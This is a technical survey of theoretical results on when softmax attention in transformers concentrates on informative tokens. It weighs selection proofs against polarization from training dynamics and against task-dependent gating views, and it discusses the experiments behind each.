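Here Θ(D) grows in proportion to D, with constants that depend on σ and the step size. The bound holds for a new input with probability at least 1 − exp(−Θ(√D)). The theorem also guarantees that v points almost exactly along v*, with no component along the positional encodings, so position affects where the head attends but is not part of its output. The final loss is below the smaller of ε and 1/D², and a matching lower bound shows this is accurate up to a constant factor.

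### How the first three steps settle the weights

At the start v is zero, so no token helps the prediction, and the first update changes v but not the attention scores. This update averages the label times the content of each token. The average is zero for every irrelevant group because those groups are independent of the label. Only the relevant group contributes, and v becomes ησ/√(2π) times v*, where η is the step size.

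At the second step, attention is still uniform but the tokens now differ in helpfulness. The relevant group always pushes the output towards the correct label, since the label is the sign of v*·x_r. Each of the other groups pushes it the wrong way about as often as the right way. Averaged over the data, the update to W therefore raises the score of position r and lowers the scores of the other positions. The resulting gap is

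g = β × D(D + 1)²/4,

where β, the coefficient of the update, is of order 1/D². The gap is therefore of order D, far more than the roughly ln D that softmax requires.

W also acquires a part that depends on the tokens' content, which can raise the score of an irrelevant group in some inputs. Zhang and colleagues show that this part stays smaller than the positional gap unless some group has an unusually large component along v*. Such inputs account for the small probability of failure. In all other inputs, the relevant group scores at least cD/6 and every other group scores at most cD/12, for some constant c. The recipe then bounds the leftover weight by D·exp(−cD/12).

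While attention is uniform, the irrelevant groups add noise to the output, and the gradient step shortens the value vector v to reduce it. When D is large, the step overshoots zero and leaves v pointing in the opposite direction to v*, with a length of order √D. For one step, the model therefore attends to the right group but gives its features the wrong sign. The third step, which uses the concentrated attention, reverses v again and gives it a length of order D. From then on W barely changes, while v eventually grows with the cube root of the number of steps. Halving the loss at this late stage takes about eight times as many steps. Most of the training time in the theorem therefore comes after attention has settled and goes into making predictions more confident.

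This account explains the theorem better than it explains the experiments. For small step sizes, the formulas for the first two steps give a gap of about η²σ²(D + 1)²/(8πD). Zhang and colleagues used η = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, so with six groups the gap after the second step is about 0.005, which raises the relevant group's weight from 0.1667 to 0.1674. At these settings, there would have to be roughly 20,000 groups for the relevant one to get 90% of the weight from the second step alone. The trained models attended mostly to the correct group after 400 steps, but the concentration must have built up gradually. The experiments therefore support the theorem's conclusion about where attention ends up, but they don't test the rapid mechanism in its proof.

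The length of the positional encodings also matters. If each had length 1, the same second step would produce a gap of order 1/D instead of D, and selection would again build up over many steps.

The theorem shows that attention concentrates on the group because the group is informative. If the labels were independent of all the variables, the first update to v would be zero and attention would stay uniform throughout training. This argument depends on using the population loss, because in a finite sample some groups would correlate with the labels by chance and v would start to change.

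### What the trained head can reuse

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the selection can help with a second task. The new task has the same relevant group but a different direction separating the labels, and its variables need not be normally distributed. Training starts with the W learned on the first task and with the value vector set to zero, and it uses each of n new examples once. The average error over those n steps is at most of order (d + D)log²n/(γ²n), plus a smaller term, where γ is the margin by which the relevant group separates the labels.

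For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite a lower bound for logistic regression on all dD variables, which needs at least on the order of dD/ε examples to reach an error of ε. With 100 groups of 100 variables, the relevant factor is 10,000 for logistic regression and 200 for the pre-trained head, so the head needs about 50 times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments with 400 new examples, test accuracy oscillated at first and then reached 100%.

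The comparison favours the transformer because pre-training on unlimited data has already identified the group. Logistic regression restricted to that group would also need far fewer examples than regression on all the variables. The transformer's advantage should disappear if a different group became relevant, because the trained head would give the new group a weight of at most exp(−Θ(D)). A token's score changes in proportion to its current weight, so further training would correct this very slowly.

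### When the informative tokens move

A task with a fixed relevant group doesn't test whether attention can learn to pick different positions in different inputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that does. Each input contains T random tokens and a list of q positions drawn at random, and the correct output is the average of the tokens at those positions.

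Wang and colleagues also merge the query and key matrices, start from zero and train on the population loss. In the simpler version of their model, each position has its own coordinate in the encoding, and the query is the sum of the encodings of the listed positions. Symmetry then keeps nearly everything at zero. A single number C describes W throughout training, and C is exactly the logit gap. Each listed token has a weight of

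1/(q + (T − q)e^(−C)).

Each listed token's weight is 1/T when the gap C is 0 and approaches 1/q as C grows. In the main experiment, with T = 200 and q = 3, the listed tokens together start with 1.5% of the weight and would reach 90% at a gap of about 6.4. C grows quickly until each listed token's weight is of order 1/q, then more and more slowly. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss falls below ε after on the order of T²d/(ηε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of entries in a token.

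The loss can be low even when much of the attention weight remains on unlisted tokens. These tokens are independent with mean zero, so their contributions largely cancel in the average. If the head in this experiment left half its weight on the 197 unlisted tokens, and the value matrix roughly doubled the output to compensate, the loss would already be down to 1.5% of its starting level. In the theorem, the weight on unlisted tokens goes to zero only because training continues until the loss does.

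Fully connected networks pass the whole input through layers of neurons without attention. Wang and colleagues prove that such a network cannot solve the task exactly if its first layer has fewer than Td neurons, whatever its depth or activation function. A transformer needs a width of order d + q log T. With the experiment's settings, a fully connected network would need at least 1,000 neurons in its first layer, compared with 175 embedding dimensions for the transformer.

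However, the proven lower bound on a narrower network's expected squared error is small. It is (T − q)/(Tq(T − 1)), or about 0.0017 in the experiment, where tokens have five entries. Always answering zero gives an error of about 1.67, about a thousand times larger. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect narrow network, but a narrow network could still come close. The theorem also does not show whether gradient descent can train a wide one.

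The larger reservation is that the query already identifies the relevant tokens. Its dot product is 1 with the encoding of each listed position and 0 with every other encoding. The model therefore only has to learn to use the positional part of the input and then amplify the match. Zhang and colleagues call this setup somewhat impractical, but acknowledge that the varying positions make the task more general than theirs.

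In single-location regression, the task from Marion and colleagues, the model has no such pointer. They proved that a simplified attention layer can still learn both directions the task requires and reach the lowest possible error in the limit of high dimension. This is a harder form of selection, but the guarantee is about prediction error and doesn't directly limit the weight left on uninformative tokens.

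### Selecting examples from a prompt

In in-context learning, a trained model performs a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed a version in which each token is a labelled example and the model has to label one further input, the query. Every input combines one of M relevant patterns with a weaker irrelevant pattern. Each task labels inputs with one relevant pattern +1, inputs with another −1, and the rest at random. The informative tokens are the examples that share the query's relevant pattern, so which tokens are informative depends on both the prompt and the query.

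After training, these examples together receive an attention mass of at least 1 − Θ(1/M^C), for a constant C greater than 1. The bound has this form because training enlarges the relevant pattern in both the query and the keys to a size of order √(log M). Their dot product, and with it the gap, is therefore of order log M, and e raised to minus a multiple of log M is a power of 1/M. The limit on the remaining weight falls much more slowly than exp(−Θ(D)), but the model is closer to a real transformer. It has separate query and key matrices and a nonlinear layer after attention, and it trains on a finite number of prompts.

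The selection also extends to tasks not seen in training. Li and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 6 of the 30 possible tasks for six patterns and tested it on the other 24. They prove that the attention bound holds for certain new patterns formed as linear combinations of the old ones, provided that the coefficients sum to at least 1. In tests with a small GPT-2 model, the classification error was below 1% when this condition held and rose when it failed.

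But the initialization gives the informative examples an advantage. The query and key matrices start with a small positive number δ along part of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the initial attention score is δ² times the dot product of the two inputs. Examples that resemble the query therefore score higher before training. With the largest permitted δ, 0.2, and the pattern length of 3 used in the experiments, sharing the query's relevant pattern raises an example's initial score by 0.36. Training has to amplify this advantage and remove the influence of the irrelevant patterns, but it doesn't have to learn to score examples by similarity.

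Induction heads in language models perform a related kind of selection. They find an earlier point in the text where the context matched the current one and copy what came next. In *Unveiling Induction Heads*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied how a two-layer transformer learns this on sequences in which each token depends on a few of its predecessors. After training converges, the first attention layer copies a window of earlier tokens, a feed-forward layer selects the predecessors that carry information about the next token, and the second attention layer compares contexts. This is feature selection in an information-theoretic sense, but much of it happens outside the attention weights, so it would not be captured by a bound on the weight of uninformative tokens.

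### Finding a weak signal without silencing the noise

In the proofs so far, the informative tokens eventually stand out clearly. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* considers inputs whose informative tokens may not stand out. Positive inputs contain a faint signal in R of their L tokens, at positions that vary, and negative inputs are pure noise. The signal has strength θ and lies along an unknown direction ξ.

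With the best possible parameters, attention can classify long inputs perfectly if the signal strength θ exceeds √(2 ln L). This threshold is roughly the largest of L random noise terms along any given direction, so a stronger signal exceeds them all. For 1,000 tokens, the threshold is about 3.7. Linear classifiers need a strength of order √L, which is about 32 for the same input if we ignore constants.

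The guarantee for trained parameters is weaker. After two gradient steps on a finite sample, the query lines up with ξ, and the alignment becomes nearly perfect as the number of examples per embedding dimension grows, but the sign may be wrong. Attending to signal-like tokens improves the prediction in positive inputs but worsens it in negative inputs, where those tokens are noise that resembles the signal by chance. If positive inputs are rare, the negative ones can dominate the gradient, and the query then points away from the signal. A large step for the bias term can prevent this, because the model then already classifies most negative inputs correctly and they contribute less to the gradient. When the alignment is poor, attention can do worse than a plain average of all tokens. The paper does not prove an upper limit on the trained model's leftover weight that shrinks to zero.

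Truong (2026), in *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, studies the same kind of query under unlimited training. Training uses no labels and adjusts the query, kept at length 1, to maximize the average squared length of the attention output. As the numbers of informative and noise tokens both go to infinity, the query converges to the signal direction or its opposite.

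Finding the direction turns out to be a different matter from concentrating the weight. Because the query has a fixed length, the average gap cannot exceed βθ, where β is a fixed factor that multiplies all scores. When the query points along the signal, the leftover weight in a long input approaches

1/(1 + e^(βθ) × R/(L − R)).

The total weight on noise tokens goes to zero only if informative tokens vastly outnumber them, but noise tokens are usually the majority. Truong ran simulations with 500 informative tokens and up to 10,000 noise tokens, and the query's alignment with the signal stayed close to 1 throughout. If βθ were 1, the formula would give the noise tokens 88% of the weight in the largest of these inputs, so the head's output would be mostly an average over noise even though the head had learned the right feature.

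| Source | Informative tokens | What the proof establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One of D groups, always the same | Leftover weight at most exp(−Θ(D)) | Independent Gaussian variables, population loss, merged query-key matrix |
| Wang and colleagues | q of T positions, listed in the query | Loss below ε after about T²d/(ηε) steps; leftover weight tends to 0 | Independent Gaussian tokens, population loss, merged query-key matrix, query that matches the targets |
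| Marion and colleagues | One token, position varies | Lowest possible error in high dimension | Squared loss, signal comparable in size to the noise |
| Li and colleagues | Examples that share the query's pattern | Leftover weight at most of order 1/M^C | Orthogonal patterns, starting parameters that favour similar examples |
| *High-Dimensional Analysis* | R of L tokens in positive inputs, positions vary | Query aligns with the signal after two steps, up to sign | Gaussian noise, sample size and dimension go to infinity together |
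| Truong | R of L tokens | Query converges to the signal direction, up to sign; leftover weight vanishes only if R/(L − R) goes to infinity | Gaussian noise, no labels, unlimited tokens and training steps |

### How much the assumptions contribute

The hardest part of statistical selection is rejecting variables that correlate with the answer but add no information beyond the other variables. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, the irrelevant groups are independent of the relevant one, so the attention head never has to do this. Any group that correlates with the label is relevant. Ranking the groups by correlation would therefore give the right answer, and the theorem cannot show that attention does more than that.

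The update rule suggests that training might favor an irrelevant group that contains a proxy for the relevant one. Suppose the proxy is a component along v* that has a correlation of 0.5 with the relevant group's component and three times its spread. The proxy adds no information once the relevant group is known. Yet after a small first step, the irrelevant group's average helpfulness is about 1.5 times that of the relevant group, so the second step would raise the irrelevant group's score the most. The theorem doesn't cover such data, so it doesn't establish whether later steps would correct the mistake.

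Merging the query and key matrices also changes the training, although a merged matrix can represent the same attention scores. When the matrices are separate, the gradient for each is multiplied by the other, so if both started at zero, neither would change and attention would stay uniform no matter how informative a token was. Zhang and colleagues present zero initialization as a way to avoid prior knowledge of the solution, but it works only because they merge the matrices. Li and colleagues keep the matrices separate but need a starting point that already measures similarity.

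Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *High-Dimensional Analysis* replaces the population loss with the loss on a finite sample, lets the informative positions vary and allows any convex loss that depends only on the product of label and output. Truong removes the labels and uses a fresh random input at each step. But neither proves that leftover weight vanishes when informative tokens are rare. The strongest limit in the table is for the task with a single fixed position. No result in the table proves a limit on leftover weight that shrinks to zero while also allowing varying positions, finite data, separate matrices and a neutral starting point.

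Several of the conclusions also hold only asymptotically. *High-Dimensional Analysis* describes the limit of infinite embedding dimension, and Truong's result needs infinitely many tokens. The theorem of Wang and colleagues applies at ordinary sizes, as long as fewer than a quarter of the tokens are informative. The bound from Zhang and colleagues, D·exp(−cD/12), holds for large finite D, but it excludes nothing until it drops below 1. With the step size and standard deviation from their experiments, that takes nearly 200,000 groups.

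## The case against: softmax training concentrates weight even when every token is equally useful

The selection proofs assume data in which some tokens matter more than others. In Varre and colleagues' model, all tokens matter equally, yet attention can still collapse onto one of them.

### A loss that leaves the attention weights open

The value-softmax model has the output

β = Vσ(a).

The vector a holds p attention scores, s₁ to s_p, and σ is softmax, so σ(a) holds the attention weights α₁ to α_p. The columns of V are the value vectors v₁ to v_p. Gradient flow trains V and a together, and the loss depends on them only through β. For logistic loss,

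ℓ(β) = ln(1 + e^(−β*·β)),

where β* is a fixed target direction, here of length 1. The loss falls towards zero as the output grows along β*.

Any set of attention weights can produce an output β if every value vector equals β, because the weights sum to 1. If v₁ equals β and the other values are zero, the head needs α₁ = 1 to produce the same output. The loss is identical in both cases, so a tendency towards either solution has to come from the training process. In the max-margin model, by contrast, putting more weight on the best-scoring token lowers the loss.

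### Why an early lead can only grow

Let mᵢ = β*·vᵢ be the alignment of token i's value with the target, and let M be the average alignment under the current attention weights. Under gradient flow, the earlier update rules for scores and values become

rate of change of sᵢ = γ αᵢ (mᵢ − M)

rate of change of mᵢ = γ αᵢ,

with γ = 1/(1 + e^M). The factor γ is the size of the loss gradient at the output. It is about one half when the output is near zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the prediction improves.

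Varre and colleagues print both equations with a minus sign in their summary of the dynamics. With that sign, a token with above-average alignment would lose score, every value would move away from the target, and the loss would rise. The full gradient calculation in their appendix and the steps of the proofs have plus signs, so the minus signs are misprints that don't affect the theorems. The plus signs also match the update rule from Agarwal and colleagues.

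The theorems for logistic loss assume that all scores start equal and that the alignments start at p different numbers, as they would after random initialization. Suppose token A starts with a higher alignment than token B. Subtracting B's equations from A's, after a change of variable for the scores, gives

rate of change of (m_A − m_B) = γ (α_A − α_B)

rate of change of (e^(−s_B) − e^(−s_A)) = γ (m_A − m_B)/Z,

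where Z is the softmax denominator. The difference of exponentials is positive exactly when A has the higher score. A's leads in alignment and in score therefore reinforce each other, and neither can return to zero.

Two results follow. The first, order preservation, is that the ranking of tokens by alignment never changes, and the ranking by attention weight matches it from the start of training. The second, repulsion, is that the difference in alignment between any two tokens keeps growing.

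All the weight therefore ends up on the token whose value vector pointed furthest along β* at the start. A different random draw of the values would put the weight on a different token, and the loss would still go to zero. Varre and colleagues' analysis of squared loss instead starts with all values at zero and unequal scores, and the token with the highest initial score stays ahead. The theorems don't cover a start in which one token has the most weight and another token's value vector is best aligned with β*.

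### How slowly the other tokens lose their weight

The main theorem shows that the loss goes to zero and the leading token's weight goes to 1. If token 1 leads, the weight of any other token j after training time t satisfies

αⱼ/α₁ ≤ 1/(1 + (δ/p) G(t)),

where δ is the smallest difference between any two initial alignments and G(t) is the total of γ accumulated up to time t. Since γ eventually falls roughly like 1/t, G(t) grows like ln t. The bound therefore goes to zero, but only like 1/ln t. A supplementary lemma improves the rate to 1/(ln t)² and shows that the leader's alignment grows without limit while the alignments of the others stay bounded.

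With two tokens, the equations can be solved numerically. Suppose tokens A and B each start with a weight of one half, and A starts with an alignment of 0.1 and B with 0. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | Weight on A | Weight on B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
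| 480,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

A's weight reaches 0.9 at time 300 but takes about 1,600 times as long to reach 0.99. Even then, the theorem's bound would allow B to have 55% of A's weight. The theorem establishes the limit but gives little information about a training run of realistic length.

Most of the learning also happens before most of the concentration. By the time the weights reach 0.60 and 0.40, the loss has fallen by about 85%. If A's initial lead were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weights would take roughly ten times as long to reach 0.90 and 0.10, and the loss would be about ten times lower by then. Whether polarization is visible in a trained model may therefore depend on how unequal the tokens were at the start and how long training continues after the task is nearly solved.

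### Why squared loss and sigmoid attention behave differently

Under squared loss, the target is an exact output, not just a direction. The factor γ becomes 1 − M, which is zero when the output matches the target. Varre and colleagues prove that γ shrinks exponentially fast, so G(t) approaches a finite value and polarization stops partway. The two tokens in the example would finish with weights of about 0.53 and 0.47.

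The strength of polarization thus depends on how slowly the gradient decays. Varre and colleagues tested this on regression problems with condition numbers from 1 to 5. The condition number measures how much the steepness of the loss varies by direction, and a high one slows training. Problems with higher condition numbers produced more concentrated attention. A loss based on KL divergence, which compares the predicted distribution with a target distribution, produced partial concentration, as squared loss does.

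The objection can explain only part of the evidence for selection. In the minimal model of *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, attention settles on the correct match even under squared error. Polarization alone would normally stop well short of that, so the structure of the task is the more likely cause.

Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function that treats each token separately, αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)), so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. The equation for the scores becomes

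rate of change of sᵢ = γ αᵢ (1 − αᵢ) mᵢ.

Sigmoid attention removes the average M, so a token with positive alignment gains score even when other tokens are better aligned. Its growth slows as its weight approaches 1, so the others can catch up. In the simulations, neither sigmoid attention nor attention based on ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) produced the polarization that softmax did.

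Varre and colleagues also tried other functions that divide by a sum, αᵢ = f(sᵢ)/(f(s₁) + … + f(s_p)). With f(x) = x, polarization was usually too weak to leave only one token, but with f(x) = x² it could do so. Polarization therefore doesn't require the exponential in softmax. Dividing by the sum fixes the total weight, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it, and the shape of f determines how concentrated the weight becomes.

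### Ten words that all reveal the label

Varre and colleagues built a classification task in which all words are equally informative, to test whether the effect appears in a transformer that processes real sequences. They divided a vocabulary into four groups, one for each label. Every input consists of ten words drawn at random from a single group, plus a classification token, and the model must predict the label for that group. Any one of the ten words is enough to identify the label, so any distribution of attention over them can solve the task. They trained the models on 10,000 such inputs.

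They then measured how much the prediction depends on a single word. They took two inputs with different labels and swapped the word in each that received the highest attention score from a given head. Each altered input then had nine words indicating its original label and one indicating the other, so a head that averaged evenly over the words would still have strong evidence for the original label. But in the softmax model with one layer and one head, the swap easily reversed the prediction.

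The vulnerability gradually decreased as Varre and colleagues added heads and a second layer. Each head still concentrated its attention, but different heads concentrated on different words, so substituting one word no longer controlled the output. The reported success rate is for the most vulnerable head in each model, which makes the decline more convincing. The decline also means that sparse attention in individual heads need not make a large model's prediction depend on one token.

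The experiment tests behaviour outside the training distribution, because the altered inputs mix words from two groups. On ordinary inputs, attending to only one word does not hurt performance.

The output depends on the word with the most attention, as the selection view predicts, but that word carries no more information than the other nine, so its attention must have another cause. A defender of the selection view could still call this a correct selection, because the ten words are redundant, like the repeated word in the earlier film review, and the head needs only one of them, though nothing in the data favors the one it picks.

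### Softmax and sigmoid attention in language models

Varre and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on an induction task. Each 13-token input starts with a fixed beginning token, continues with random tokens, and ends with a cue that corresponds to one of the earlier tokens, followed by the token that came after that earlier token. The model has to predict this last token. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave the beginning token more than 90% of its weight at the random positions, where there is no useful information to find. Among models with an induction accuracy above 95%, those whose attention functions produce positive weights and divide them by their sum consistently had more sink heads than versions without the division.

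The sinks depended on a small penalty in the loss, weighted by 0.2, for predictions at the random positions. Without it, most heads duplicated one another and almost no sinks formed with any attention function, including softmax. Normalization alone was therefore not enough to produce sinks in this task, and the loss also had to favor a steady output where no useful prediction was possible.

The largest comparison uses two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and the other with sigmoid attention. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues trained both by the same recipe on sequences of 4,096 tokens for *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024). Varre and colleagues ran both models on 1,000 text samples of up to 256 tokens each and measured the average share of each head's total attention weight that fell on the highest-scoring token.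 This share was significantly higher in the softmax model.

The softmax heads concentrated more of their weight on one token than the sigmoid heads did, but this brought no visible benefit. Across the English benchmarks that Ramapuram and colleagues report, the softmax model averaged 59.0% and the sigmoid model 59.6%.

The sigmoid formula itself may account for little of the difference. Ramapuram and colleagues recommend subtracting ln n from each score, where n is the sequence length, which gives a weight of

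e^(sᵢ)/(e^(sᵢ) + n).

For scores well below ln n (about 8.3 when n is 4,096), this is almost proportional to e^(sᵢ), so the same scores would give nearly the same shares as softmax. Unless the highest scores are very large, the two models must differ mainly in the scores they learned.

But the comparison doesn't show why the sigmoid and softmax heads learned different scores. A sigmoid head can produce almost no output by giving every token a tiny weight. A softmax head must distribute a total weight of 1, so it may learn to put that weight on a harmless token when it has nothing to contribute. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) attributes sinks to this constraint rather than to training dynamics, and shows that ReLU attention can solve the same task without them.

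Measurements of sinks in other language models fit both explanations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports a sink rate of 18.18% with softmax attention, 0.44% with sigmoid attention, and 30.24% with sigmoid weights divided by their sum. The validation losses were almost the same, at 3.73, 3.70 and 3.74. Polarization and the need to place a fixed total weight somewhere both require normalization, so removing it eliminates both possible causes. These experiments show that the attention function affects concentration, but they can't show that the dynamics in the theorem are responsible.

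### Localized attention and the query-key eigenvalues

Attention can also favour some tokens because of the overall structure of the query-key weights. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, studied this through the eigenvalues of the combined query-key matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along particular directions. They found that attention localizes when the eigenvalues cluster around a nonzero mean, and becomes uniform when their mean is zero.

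In the simplest case, a matrix's eigenvalues are all equal and positive. The matrix then multiplies every vector by the same positive number, so a token's attention score is proportional to its dot product with the query token. Bao and colleagues model the sequence as a random walk, in which each token equals the previous one plus random noise. The final token supplies the query, and later tokens share more of their history with it, so they score higher on average. With negative eigenvalues, earlier tokens score higher, and in both cases the difference doesn't depend on which tokens are informative.

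However, Bao and colleagues use "localized" in an unusual sense. They replace softmax with straight-line segments that stop at 0 and 1, and calculate the probability that a token's approximate weight falls between those limits, the only range where its score can affect the gradient. Attention is localized if this probability is high for just a few tokens. If r, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the scaling factor for the scores, is above 2, the theory predicts that these tokens form a band that starts in the middle of the sequence and covers 1/r of it. For r = 5.12, the band covers about a fifth of the positions. The tokens after the band are left out because their approximate weights have reached 1, not because the head ignores them.

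Bao and colleagues also find that this form of localization accompanies higher attention entropy, which means more evenly distributed weights. Polarization lowers entropy, so it is a different phenomenon, and localization in this sense is not evidence that weight collapses onto one token.

In a test on Wikipedia text, Bao and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a penalty that kept the eigenvalues small while holding their sum near 1. Stronger penalties raised the entropy and improved the model's predictions. They suggest that the model was better at selecting relevant tokens, but they did not measure relevance, and they acknowledge that the reason for the improvement is unclear. They also treat the query-key weights as independent of the input and don't explain how ordinary training would produce such eigenvalues. The finding supports the critics on a limited point, that a preference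 for certain positions can arise from the query-key weights and the correlations between tokens, without any connection to the correct answer.

### What a model without inputs leaves out

The main reply to Varre and colleagues is that the value-softmax model has no varying inputs. Each "token" is a slot with its own freely adjustable score and value, and the target is the same at every step, so no slot can carry information that another lacks. The model therefore cannot be used to test whether training would respond to differences in how informative tokens are.

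A transformer computes scores and values from the tokens using matrices shared by all inputs. As in the signed-frequency result of Wu and colleagues, the training updates from different examples add up for a word that indicates the label and largely cancel for one that does not. The early lead can then reflect the data, if it exceeds the initial random differences. The feedback that amplifies an accidental lead in the value-softmax model would also amplify this informative one.

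Varying inputs can also prevent a single token from becoming the best choice everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues show that a token's value moves in the direction that helps the positions attending to it, weighted by how much attention each gives it. If a small group of positions uses the token heavily, its value becomes specialized for that group. Training then favors attending elsewhere for positions that require different content. In the value-softmax model, however, every update pulls towards the same β*, so a value that is useful for one purpose is useful for all of them. Varre and colleagues acknowledge this alignment as a key limitation, though polarization persisted in their regression experiments when the alignment was not exact.

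Polarization also predicts the growing sparsity that Tarzanagh and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10, so that result can't distinguish it from feature selection. The experiments by Wu and colleagues are stronger evidence for selection, because words that were more reliable indicators of the label received higher attention scores, and an accidental early lead would not produce that ordering. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues is even less open to this objection, because starting all parameters at zero gives no position a random advantage. One could test any other model directly by keeping its initial parameters, moving the information to a different token and training again. If the attention follows the information, the initial values alone did not determine the outcome.

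Joint training on varying inputs doesn't always push attention to a single token either. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, trained one-layer models to predict the next token in sequences of 64 tokens. Each of four classes had ten distinct tokens that identified it, and all four shared ten common tokens that carried no information about the class. The models predicted the right answer with high confidence, but the attention mass on the distinct tokens varied widely between versions.

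To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the total attention on the distinct tokens, spread it evenly over them and trained only the output-value weights. With separate output and value matrices, as in a standard transformer, the loss came close to zero even when the distinct tokens had only 0.2 of the attention. Raising their share to 0.4 still helped early in training, but beyond that the benefit quickly disappeared. They conclude that attention tends to stabilize at values such as 0.4. Once the output-value weights have made the loss small, little gradient remains to move the attention scores, which is also why the two-token example slows down.

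## The conditional view: concentration depends on the task and on which weights learn faster

In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's experiments, attention tends to stabilize with about 0.4 of its weight on informative tokens. This fits neither view well, because the selection theorems predict that this share approaches 1, and the polarization theorem predicts that a single token takes nearly all the weight. Other recent work treats selection as real but conditional, with the amount of concentration depending on whether the task rewards it and on how training divides the learning between the query-key and output-value weights.

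### A linear map and a gate

Sometimes softmax attention has nothing to select. Suppose that a prompt is very long and that its tokens come from one normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Γ, which describes their spread. Softmax multiplies each token's influence by the exponential of its score. Reweighting a normal distribution in this way shifts its centre but leaves its shape unchanged, so the head's output for a query z is

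V(m + ΓUz),

where U is the merged query-key matrix and V is the value matrix. The output is a straight-line function of the query, and each token's share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the prompt grows. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, proved that attention over a finite prompt approaches this kind of limit as the prompt gets longer, and that the approximation holds throughout training. Their error bound shrinks like a power of the prompt length, but the power is smaller when the tokens are more spread out.

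Gabet and colleagues replaced the single distribution with a mixture of clusters that all have covariance Γ. Cluster k has centre mₖ and supplies a fraction πₖ of the tokens. The output then splits exactly into two parts:

VΓUz + V(α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + …).

The first part is a linear map. The second is a gate that averages the cluster centres, weighting each cluster k by its attention mass αₖ. These masses are the softmax of ln πₖ + mₖ·Uz, so they change with the query. A head can attend mainly to one cluster for one query and to another for the next, but it selects groups of tokens rather than single tokens.

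### Classification, where the gate is redundant

Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method for separating two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. The best boundary between such classes is a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. Gabet and colleagues gave a softmax head a prompt of labelled examples and a new input x to classify. They showed that its prediction reduces to

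w·x + b + rσ(s₀ + s·x),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, s₀ depends only on how common the classes are, and the attention parameters determine w, b, r and s. The term with σ comes from the gate. The value of σ is the attention mass on the positive examples, and r measures how much the output depends on it.

A head can reach the optimum in two ways. If s is zero, the attention mass on each class equals the proportion of examples in that class, whatever the query. If r is zero, the output doesn't depend on the gate, so s can take any value. The attention may then be sharply concentrated, shifting almost entirely from one class to the other as the query changes, without affecting the prediction. The task therefore doesn't determine how selective an optimal head's attention will be.

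The extra gate does little harm to training. When the class means are not mirror images of each other, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global optimum or a saddle, which has a downhill direction. This doesn't prove that training converges, because the parameters could grow without limit while the predictions approach the optimum. Gabet and colleagues proved convergence from starting points close to a solution with r = 0 and nonzero s. They also proved it for equally common, mirror-image classes, from a specially chosen start that keeps the prediction linear throughout.

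### Denoising, where the gate is essential

In the denoising task, the head receives a noisy observation z of a point from one of two clusters and has to estimate the original point. Let γ² be the variance within each cluster and ξ² the variance of the noise, in every direction. If the two centres are equally far from the origin, the best estimate is

γ²/(γ² + ξ²) × z + ξ²/(γ² + ξ²) × (β₁m₁ + β₂m₂),

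where βₖ is the probability that the point came from cluster k, given the observation.

In one simulation, the centres were (3, 0) and (0, 3), with γ = 1 and ξ = 2. The estimate is then one fifth of the observation plus four fifths of the average of the centres, weighted by the probability of each cluster. If the clusters are equally common, an observation at (3, 0) comes from the first cluster with probability 0.86, and the best estimate is about (2.66, 0.34). If ξ were 4, the probability would be 0.63. The ideal gate is therefore flatter when the data are noisier, and putting all the weight on the more likely cluster would make the estimate worse.

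A single head can match these probabilities exactly, but it applies the same value matrix to the observation and the average of the centres, when one needs to be multiplied by 0.2 and the other by 0.8. One head therefore suffices only when γ² = ξ², which makes the two factors equal. Two softmax heads can always produce the best estimate. Linear attention cannot, however many layers it has, because its output is always linear in z, while the best estimate changes nonlinearly as the observation moves from one cluster towards the other.

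These results concern what the heads can represent. The evidence that training finds the solution comes from a numerical experiment on the two-dimensional example, in which stochastic gradient descent brought the error close to the minimum. Gabet and colleagues also constructed a layer that denoises new mixtures using a residual connection, which adds the input back to the attention output. The layer's fixed parameters depend only on γ² and ξ², and it gets the cluster centres and proportions from the prompt. Gabet and colleagues did not prove that training finds these parameters.

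Repeating the denoising step can produce either averaging or selection. Suppose there are two equally common clusters, each a single point. If their centres are at most 2ξ apart, repeated denoising moves every input to the midpoint between them. If they are farther apart, almost every input moves to one of two points, which lie close to the centres when the separation is large.

### Softmax against linear attention when one token matters

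In single-location regression, the output depends on one token in an unknown position. The optimal softmax head found by Duranthon and colleagues gives each token a weight equal to the probability that it is the informative one, given the whole input. If several tokens could plausibly be the informative one, the optimal head divides its attention among them, so the best possible prediction puts some weight on uninformative tokens. The head's query-key parameters then have a finite optimum, unlike those in the max-margin theorems.

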